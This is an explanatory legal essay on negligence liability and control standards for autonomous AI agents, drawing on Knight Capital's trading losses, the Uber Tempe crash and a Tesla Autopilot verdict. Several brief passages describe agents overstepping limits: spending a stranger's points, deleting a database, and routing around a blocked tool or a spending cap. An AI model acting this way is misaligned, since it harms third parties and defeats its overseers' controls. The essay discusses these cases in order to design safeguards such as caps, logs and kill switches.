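# Ethical and operational standards for autonomous AI agents: what a legal duty of care could require

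## What an AI agent is and what the law of negligence asks

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service, with little or no human direction between steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy goods. When an agent harms someone who has no contract with the companies behind it, that person's main route to compensation in common-law countries such as England, Singapore and the United States is a negligence claim. Under the law of negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness.

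Judges developed negligence law in cases about human acts. When an AI agent causes harm, software has chosen the harmful act, sometimes against its instructions, and a court must decide what the people who made or used the software owed to the person harmed. Lawyers divide that question into the duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain others) and the standard of care (the level of caution the duty requires in the circumstances).

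### One task, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks for a flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday for no more than $300. A chatbot replies with text listing some airlines and typical fares, perhaps with advice on when to book. The traveller still has to open a website, pick a seat and pay, and can notice at any point that something is wrong.

An agent booking a flight begins with a plan to search, compare fares, reserve a seat, pay, and send the confirmation. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool, such as flight search, and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step. Suppose the search finds a $280 fare, but when the model calls the booking tool, the airline's system reports that the fare has expired. The model now has to make a new plan. The next cheapest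 seat costs $340, and the agent might stop and ask the user, look for a train, or buy the seat anyway.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same loop, in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. A tutorial for DSPy, a toolkit for programming language models, uses the common example of an airline agent, which can book, change and cancel trips and raises a support ticket when it cannot handle a request. In November 2026, United banned agents from booking on travellers' behalf, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules, as CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

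Whether the agent buys the $340 seat depends on more than the model. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. The model may fail to follow a $300 ceiling that appears only in its instructions, but if the payment tool rejects any charge above $300, the purchase fails whatever the model does. Both ceilings are scope limits, which are restrictions on what an agent can reach, spend or change.

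Other controls bring a person back into the process. An approval step makes the agent wait for someone's consent before it acts. Human override is the wider practical ability to stop, refuse or reverse an agent's actions, and a kill switch halts all of its activity at once. An action log records instructions, tool calls, approvals and results, so someone can find out afterwards why the traveller paid $340.

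These controls have drawbacks. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can instead present a whole plan for approval before it starts, and the user can still step in later. But in the example, the user would have approved the first plan before the fare expired, and the trouble began with the second plan.

### Levels of autonomy, and the parties

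Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose defining agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning surroundings in which the same action can have different results. They grade systems on five levels, according to how much of a program's flow the model controls. The last column of the table applies these levels to the flight.

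| Level | What the model controls | What people control | The flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything | The model rewrites a fare list in plain English |
| Router | When a function runs | How each function works | The model sends the request to the booking code or the cancellation code |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions run | The model fills in the cities and the date of a search |
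| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and when to stop | Which functions exist | The model searches, books, fails and tries again |
| Fully autonomous agent | The whole flow, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | The model writes its own program to book on a site for which it has no tool |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people grows as users give up more control, and that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy. They reviewed products and literature, considering one value at a time (accuracy, safety, privacy and so on). Their conclusion therefore rests on reasoning about how errors compound, not on accident counts.

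The top level is also hard to define. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one that defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and it describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. The table by Mitchell and colleagues describes its top level as writing and running new code, which many coding agents already do every day, although their text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". The same coding agent could therefore be at the top of one scale and in the middle of another, which is awkward for any law that sets duties by level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A provider can make even a very capable model ask for approval before every purchase. This idea seems more useful for negligence, because a person can make a design decision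 carelessly.

Several companies usually share those decisions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew on a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community for its discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which sorts the parties by role. The developer trains the underlying model. The system provider builds an agent from a model and tools and offers it to others; in the example, this is the company behind the travel assistant. The deployer is an organisation that uses an agent for its own purposes, such as a travel agency that uses the assistant to serve customers. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with those who built or ran it. IMDA also lists the firms that supply tools and building platforms, and notes that one organisation can hold several roles.

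### The elements of negligence

A shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. To recover money, the customer normally has to prove every element of negligence. IMDA describes these elements as broadly the same across common-law countries.

Negligence first requires a duty of care. The shopkeeper owes customers reasonable care because anyone who invites people into a shop can foresee that a wet floor might hurt them. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. Courts in Singapore also look for proximity, which means a close enough relationship between the two sides, and for policy reasons against a duty. A shopkeeper's relationship with a customer easily meets these requirements, but a software company's relationship with a stranger on the other side of the world may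 not.

Breach is conduct below the standard of care, in this case leaving a wet floor unmarked. Courts usually test causation by asking whether the customer would still have fallen if the sign had been there (the "but for" test). If she was reading her phone and would have walked past the sign, its absence did not cause her fall. Remoteness (proximate cause in American law) excludes consequences too far removed from the carelessness. A broken wrist is the type of injury one expects from a wet floor. If the hospital visit made the customer miss an auction and lose the profit on a painting, a court would probably call that loss too remote. The last element is damage, an actual loss that the claimant can prove and put a figure on, so a customer who skids but keeps her balance has no claim, however careless the shopkeeper was.

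Suppose the travel agent, short of money for the $340 seat, finds a stranger's frequent-flyer number in a shared mailbox and spends the stranger's points. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the stranger has to find a person or company whose earlier choice was careless. Perhaps the deployer gave the agent access to the mailbox for no good reason, or the system provider never tested what the agent does when it runs out of budget. Each can blame the other. Many members of IMDA's working group expected that proving which party caused a given incident would be difficult and costly. The defendants can also argue that nobody would have expected this particular theft. How far foreseeability extends in such cases is at issue in California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over a break-in by its agents.

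*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that lawyers exaggerate the novelty of AI agents. Herbosch accepts that agents differ from traditional software, whose programmers specify a response to each input ("if X, then Y"), and that their makers cannot fully predict them. But courts in medical malpractice cases already deal with causes that nobody can trace exactly, since it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have changed a patient's recovery. He concludes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, should be refined for complex and opaque systems rather than replaced. His argument answers the claim that the rules of causation cannot in principle be applied to AI agents, but it is less help to the stranger with the missing points, who still has to pay for the experts.

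### How much care is enough

The best-known answer comes from an American case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). On January 4, 1944, workers from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the lines of the barge Anna C, then cast off another line. Six barges, including the Anna C, drifted away together. The Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

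Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault, which would reduce what the owner could recover. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failure to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the loss to be expected without it. Strictly, the right-hand side should count only the loss that the precaution would prevent. A spending cap that halves the chance of a loss saves half of P × L, and its cost has to be weighed against that half.

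Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that P rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that B includes more than an attendant's wage, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in such a busy harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The court did not reduce the owner's claim for the collision, because an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. It did make the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant could have called for pumps.

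Both points also apply to agents. A company that fails to monitor its agent is liable for the harm that monitoring would have prevented, and perhaps only for that harm. The burden of requiring human approval includes losing the speed that made the agent worth using, so the formula is clearest for precautions that impose little burden, such as a log or a spending cap. P, the probability of harm, is the least reliable term because developers replace their models every few months, and a failure rate measured on one version may not predict the next version's. A coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database in 2026 provides some real numbers for these terms.

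### Liability without fault

Strict liability applies however careful someone was, so the shopkeeper would pay for the broken wrist even after drying the floor and putting out a sign. Courts reserve it mostly for unusually dangerous activities. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner's reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the landowner had to pay without proof of negligence. Some members of IMDA's group found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent that acts outside its instructions, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, strict liability suits cases where the responsible party is clear but a breach is too hard to prove. It still gives that party a reason to be careful or to give up the activity.

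Product liability is strict liability for defective products. If the floor polish was abnormally slippery, its maker pays, however carefully the factory worked. It is harder to apply this rule to agents because software may not count as a product. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* In the European Union, AI systems that reach the market after December 9, 2026 do count as products.

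A statutory duty comes from legislation that requires something specific, such as non-slip flooring in shops. A shopkeeper with smooth tiles breaches it even if no one falls. Depending on the statute, a regulator may impose a fine, and an injured customer may have a right to sue.

### Why the claim runs against people and companies

The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law it means a person authorised to act for someone else, the principal. Both can own property and be sued, as can a company, which is a legal person. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages, so a judgment against it would compensate nobody. The UK Competition and Markets Authority starts from the same premise in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which holds businesses responsible for their dealings with consumers whether they act through people or AI systems.

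An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, a rule called vicarious liability. Whittaker explains that this rule requires a wrong by another legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, though an employer can be for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. If a clerk leaves the shop floor wet, a customer who slips only has to show that the clerk was careless. If a robot run by an AI agent does so, the customer has to show that the shop, or the robot's supplier, was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the machine. Replacing staff with software can therefore make a negligence claim harder to win, even if nobody intends it to.

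### Three ways to frame a standard

Legislators and courts can define the required care by result, by conduct or by a list of measures. A standard set by result would require the AI travel agent to be as safe as a careful human clerk. The provider could choose how to meet it, and the standard would adapt as technology improves. But someone has to decide which clerk to use for comparison, and whether to compare average performance or single acts. An agent might make fewer booking errors than any human over a thousand trips but once spend a stranger's points, which no careful clerk would do. It would meet the standard if judged on its average but fail if judged on that act.

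Negligence law already judges conduct by a standard of reasonable care. As Interface describes, judges decide what is reasonable by drawing on industry standards, research, official guidance and existing legal requirements, so the standard tightens as knowledge of the risks grows. But a company learns exactly what care it owed only after the harm, from a court. IMDA's group generally agreed that too few safeguards would be a breach, but also heard that a "reasonable" level is difficult to define because a developer who builds an autonomous system has deliberately left the detailed decisions to it.

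If the law lists specific measures, such as keeping an action log, limiting access to accounts and requiring consent before payment, a company knows in advance what to do and an inspector can check that it did. But the measures may not prevent harm, since a provider can satisfy the list with an approval step that users click through without reading. Lists also become outdated. Unless the legislation settles the point, a court will still have to decide whether a company that did everything on the list has met its duty or only the minimum.

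## Knight Capital's trading losses and the rules on automated trading

Since 2011, American stockbrokers have had to follow a list of safety requirements, including automatic checks on orders before they are sent to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought its first case under these requirements against Knight Capital, a broker whose software ran out of control for 45 minutes in 2012. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, and one of its servers was running the wrong rules. But it acted faster than anyone could supervise, and the SEC had to decide what safeguards Knight should have put in place beforehand.

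### August 1, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains that the firm's order router took in a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. A function called Power Peg had counted the shares as they were traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop when a parent order was complete.

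In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The programme began on August 1. From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or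 roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff saw large positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made up over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

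Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty and an outside review of its controls, without admitting or denying the findings.

### The market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks and lists what they must include. Knight had some form of control in place for almost every item on that list.

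| The rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Rejection of orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no automatic link to order entry |
| Rejection of orders with an abnormal price or size, and of apparent duplicates | Checks on orders before they reached the router, but no comparison of what left it with what had entered |
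| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document that left out an important trading desk until July 2012 |
| A review at least once a year | Reviews that never considered whether the router might malfunction |
| Yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A signed statement that Knight had "processes" to comply |

An automatic link between the $2 million limit and the router would have stopped the router after about a second, at the day's average rate of trading. Without that link, Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight relied instead on a person watching a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so that person had to know them already. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, which suggests that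 it could have built one for the router too.

The rule also requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot set the limits. A broker may assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end investor better, but the first broker cannot assign the financial limits and remains responsible for the whole system.

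### Breach without a forecast

The SEC dated Knight's violation from July 14, 2011, when the rule's first requirements took effect. Knight was therefore in breach for more than a year before the August 1 loss, and would have been in breach even if the loss had never happened. It was in breach because a router can malfunction and Knight had no adequate check between its router and the market. The SEC did not have to prove that a reasonable broker would have foreseen this particular chain of a missed server, a reused marker and a counter moved seven years earlier. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said when the settlement was announced that brokers must ask of each component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013).

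Hawke's question suits AI agents well. For example, a provider may be unable to predict how its travel-booking agent will misbehave, but it can still ask how much money the agent could spend if it did.

The rule differs from negligence less than it first appears. Negligence requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not usually the exact sequence of events. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The rule mainly removes the need to argue over what a reasonable broker would have done. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the event. If that check had cost $1,000 in staff time, Learned Hand's formula would have justified it for removing a 1-in-460,000 chance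 of a $460 million loss. Knight did not make the check, even though it already had a strong financial reason to do so because the loss would fall on the firm itself.

A list of required controls still leaves room for judgement, because the controls must be "reasonably designed". In 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that each one worked, and concluded that the firm complied. A missing control is also much easier to identify after an accident. Because Knight settled, no court tested the SEC's reading of the rule. The $12 million went to the US Treasury rather than to investors, and anyone who had bought at an inflated price that morning would have needed a separate claim for compensation.

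### Europe's rules and the kill switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out a longer list of duties for European firms that trade by algorithm. Before its trading software goes live, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must record every material change, including who made it and who approved it. It must also set limits in advance on the value and number of orders and on how many markets the software can reach. These duties apply in full to software that the firm buys from someone else.

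Once the software is running, the firm has to assess its own systems every year and test them at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If it has internal auditors, they audit the resulting report. Every order passes through checks on price, value and volume, much as in the American rule. The EU also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This would probably have caught Power Peg, which kept repeating orders without stopping.

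The regulation requires firms to have "kill functionality", a kill switch for trading. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one source of orders without stopping them all. Separately, it must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. The AI Kill Switch Act, an American measure, is named after the same kind of control.

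A kill switch cancels waiting orders but cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight's 4 million would have stood. This is why speed matters. The EU requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event, and at Knight's average rate five seconds meant about 7,400 trades and $850,000 of the eventual loss. Someone also has to decide to use the switch, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A duty to have a kill switch therefore achieves little unless the company also specifies who may use it and when they should.

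### Which controls suit an AI agent

A share order is easy to check because it has a quantity and a price. In simplified form, a filter rejects the order if

E + p × q > C

where E is the firm's existing exposure, p the price, q the number of shares and C the cap. The filter does not have to judge whether the trade is wise. An AI agent's actions have no common unit. In one hour an agent might send forty emails, change a line of code, delete a folder and pay a $30 invoice. Nobody can add these up, and the deleted folder may matter more than all the rest.

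Spending caps can apply directly to AI agents because payments have amounts. The American rule's requirement for aggregate limits is worth copying, since an agent that cannot pay $340 at once may otherwise pay it in two parts. Rate limits can also apply, because software can count tool calls of any kind, and they would stop an agent stuck in a loop. However, they work only against harm that accumulates, and an agent can delete a database with one command.

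Halting is harder to apply to AI agents. A sent email cannot be recalled the way an unexecuted order can. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave both the old and the new database incomplete, so a deployer needs something like the EU's duty to plan for an orderly shutdown. The principle of exclusive control seems to me the most useful for agents, though that is my judgement and not part of the trading rules. Applied to agents, it means that whoever sets an agent's limits should make sure the agent cannot change them.

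Brokers control the trading limits because customers have reasons to exceed them. An AI agent may likewise try to get around a limit that interferes with its goal.

Other controls have no close equivalent for AI agents. Knight could have compared the shares customers ordered with the shares its router bought, but an instruction such as "reduce our cloud bill" provides no such number to check an agent's actions against. A deployer can instead set rules by type of action, such as letting the agent read files freely but requiring approval before it deletes any. But the same command can delete a temporary file or the only backup, so the type of action is a poor guide to the harm. Limiting the agent's credentials can at least deny it access to some systems.

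Testing also gives less assurance about an AI agent than about a trading algorithm. The EU requires testing methods that ensure a trading algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". A language model may respond differently to the same input, and its users can ask for almost anything. Tests can estimate how often an agent fails, but they cannot cover every task. Knight's router also could not look for another route when a filter rejected an order. An agent can make a new plan, so if a check blocks one tool, the agent may use another.

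### AI agents that trade

The rules on automated trading need the least adaptation for AI agents that trade. Several American brokers opened trading to such agents in 2026. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists Public in March, Robinhood in May, and Coinbase and SoFi in June. Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect an outside agent to a separate account and disconnect the agent with one tap. The agent can reach only the money in that account. The company states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

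That disclaimer does not remove the checks on orders. *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says the rule applies whether a broker trades for itself, trades for customers, or gives customers direct access. The rule's text does not distinguish between orders by who or what chose the trade, so a broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must apply the same filters as for any other order. Those filters mainly protect the broker and the market, and an agent could pass all of them while losing a customer's entire $5,000 in fifty ordinary trades.

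The customer depends more on the product's design. At launch, Robinhood said agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Its later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approval of each trade as on by default and warns that agents' strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A customer who turns approvals off has a disconnect button, but it helps only if the customer is watching, and Knight's monitoring screen had the same weakness.

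In June 2026, seven members of Congress wrote to the SEC's chairman to ask whether the agency had required order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs for agentic trading (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties, and requested answers by July 31. The market access rule partly settles the second question, because it keeps the broker responsible for financial limits. It does not specify whether a broker must protect customers from the poor judgement of agents the customers chose themselves.

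FINRA has so far relied on guidance. In January 2026, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* described limits on scope and strong logging as emerging baseline expectations, with no formal rule changes yet. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's oversight report for 2027, published in December, suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A brokerage that followed this advice would keep its own agents out of the kind of system that Robinhood has opened to its customers' agents.

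## The Uber crash in Tempe and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In 2018, Uber relied on a person watching the road to catch mistakes by its self-driving test cars, as Knight Capital had relied on a person watching a screen to catch mistakes in its trading software. On the evening of March 18, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat but not the company. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, will answer for how an authorised car drives itself.

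### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It does not assign legal fault, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is based partly on the car's sensor records and video from a camera that faced the driver. The car, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit.

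| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classed her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
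| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause on braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer left |
| 0 | | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds later |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

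When the software finally predicted a collision, Uber's settings kept it from braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. Uber had also set the software to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not merely to reduce the speed of the impact. By the end of the pause, it was too late to prevent the collision, so the software would not brake hard.

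The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The automatic brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard car either stopped before hitting the dummy or slowed significantly.

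By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. In Learned Hand's formula, the burden of this precaution was at most nine months of engineering work, which is weighed against the risk of a death.

### The driver and her supervisors

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the same street during an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had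 two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. After these cases, Uber could hardly argue that a distracted driver was unforeseeable. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

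About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver took over the second person's job of recording unusual events on the tablet. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, or might have discouraged the driver from watching television.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all of these to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

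The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to another county. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter. The case then went back to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

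NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the driver's lawyers told the hearing she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". Both sides could be right. Criminal liability needs more than ordinary carelessness, so the decision not to charge Uber does not show that it took reasonable care. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and no civil court decided whether it had.

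### Why people monitor automation badly

The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it usually works. The problem tends to grow as the automation improves, because people who rarely see failures have less reason to look for them.

The Board cites an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) in which volunteers at a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. The volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. These sessions were far shorter than a working shift, but they suggest that inattention depends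 heavily on what else a person has to do, and Uber had recently given its drivers a second task.

People can also trust automation after watching it fail. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided 26 volunteers to a room, making obvious mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then staged a fire with artificial smoke, and every volunteer followed the robot away from a clearly marked exit. The experiment measured obedience in a brief emergency, not the ability to stay alert for hours.

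Htin attributes Vasquez's streaming of a television show to boredom with a reliable system. But the stream began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain it. Boredom from earlier trips might, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

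One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where they mainly monitored the automation. They failed to recover from a stall that was fairly simple to correct, and the plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

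Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and accepts that the pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians' only sign of the error was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public.

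Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She could probably have prevented the crash by looking up, so she had more control than the phrase implies. But she had no control over Uber's decisions to include the braking pause, switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second crew member.

Htin, a lawyer writing in the digest of Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, proposes that courts judge oversight by a person's capacity to intervene. Laws such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act call for human oversight, but Htin thinks they do too little to ensure that it can work. Someone who is present but has no real influence is only a "warm body". Under the proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge without designing the job around human limits. It would also have to train that person to handle failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust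 enough for people to oversee. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor systems after release and report serious failures.

Htin uses Learned Hand's formula to explain the problem. Suppose a hospital buys software because it finds tumours from patterns no doctor can see. The burden of having a doctor verify each result is effectively infinite, so under the formula, failing to verify is never negligent. Htin would instead count the cost of building a system that people can check, which falls on the hospital and the developer.

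When nobody can explain how an AI system caused harm, Htin would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, because a developer could complete all the paperwork and still leave a person one second to react. The capacity test is more promising, since a court can often measure capacity. Uber's car alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop it. For an AI agent, a court could look at how many approval requests a person received per hour, what information came with them, and whether the person could refuse.

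### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can hold both the driver and the company responsible. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

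McGee settled with the claimants. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for a distracted driver's mistake. In August 2025, the jury put 33 per cent of the responsibility on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together, those sums are Tesla's 33 per cent share of about $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so most of the nearly $243 million total does not depend directly on Tesla's share of the responsibility.

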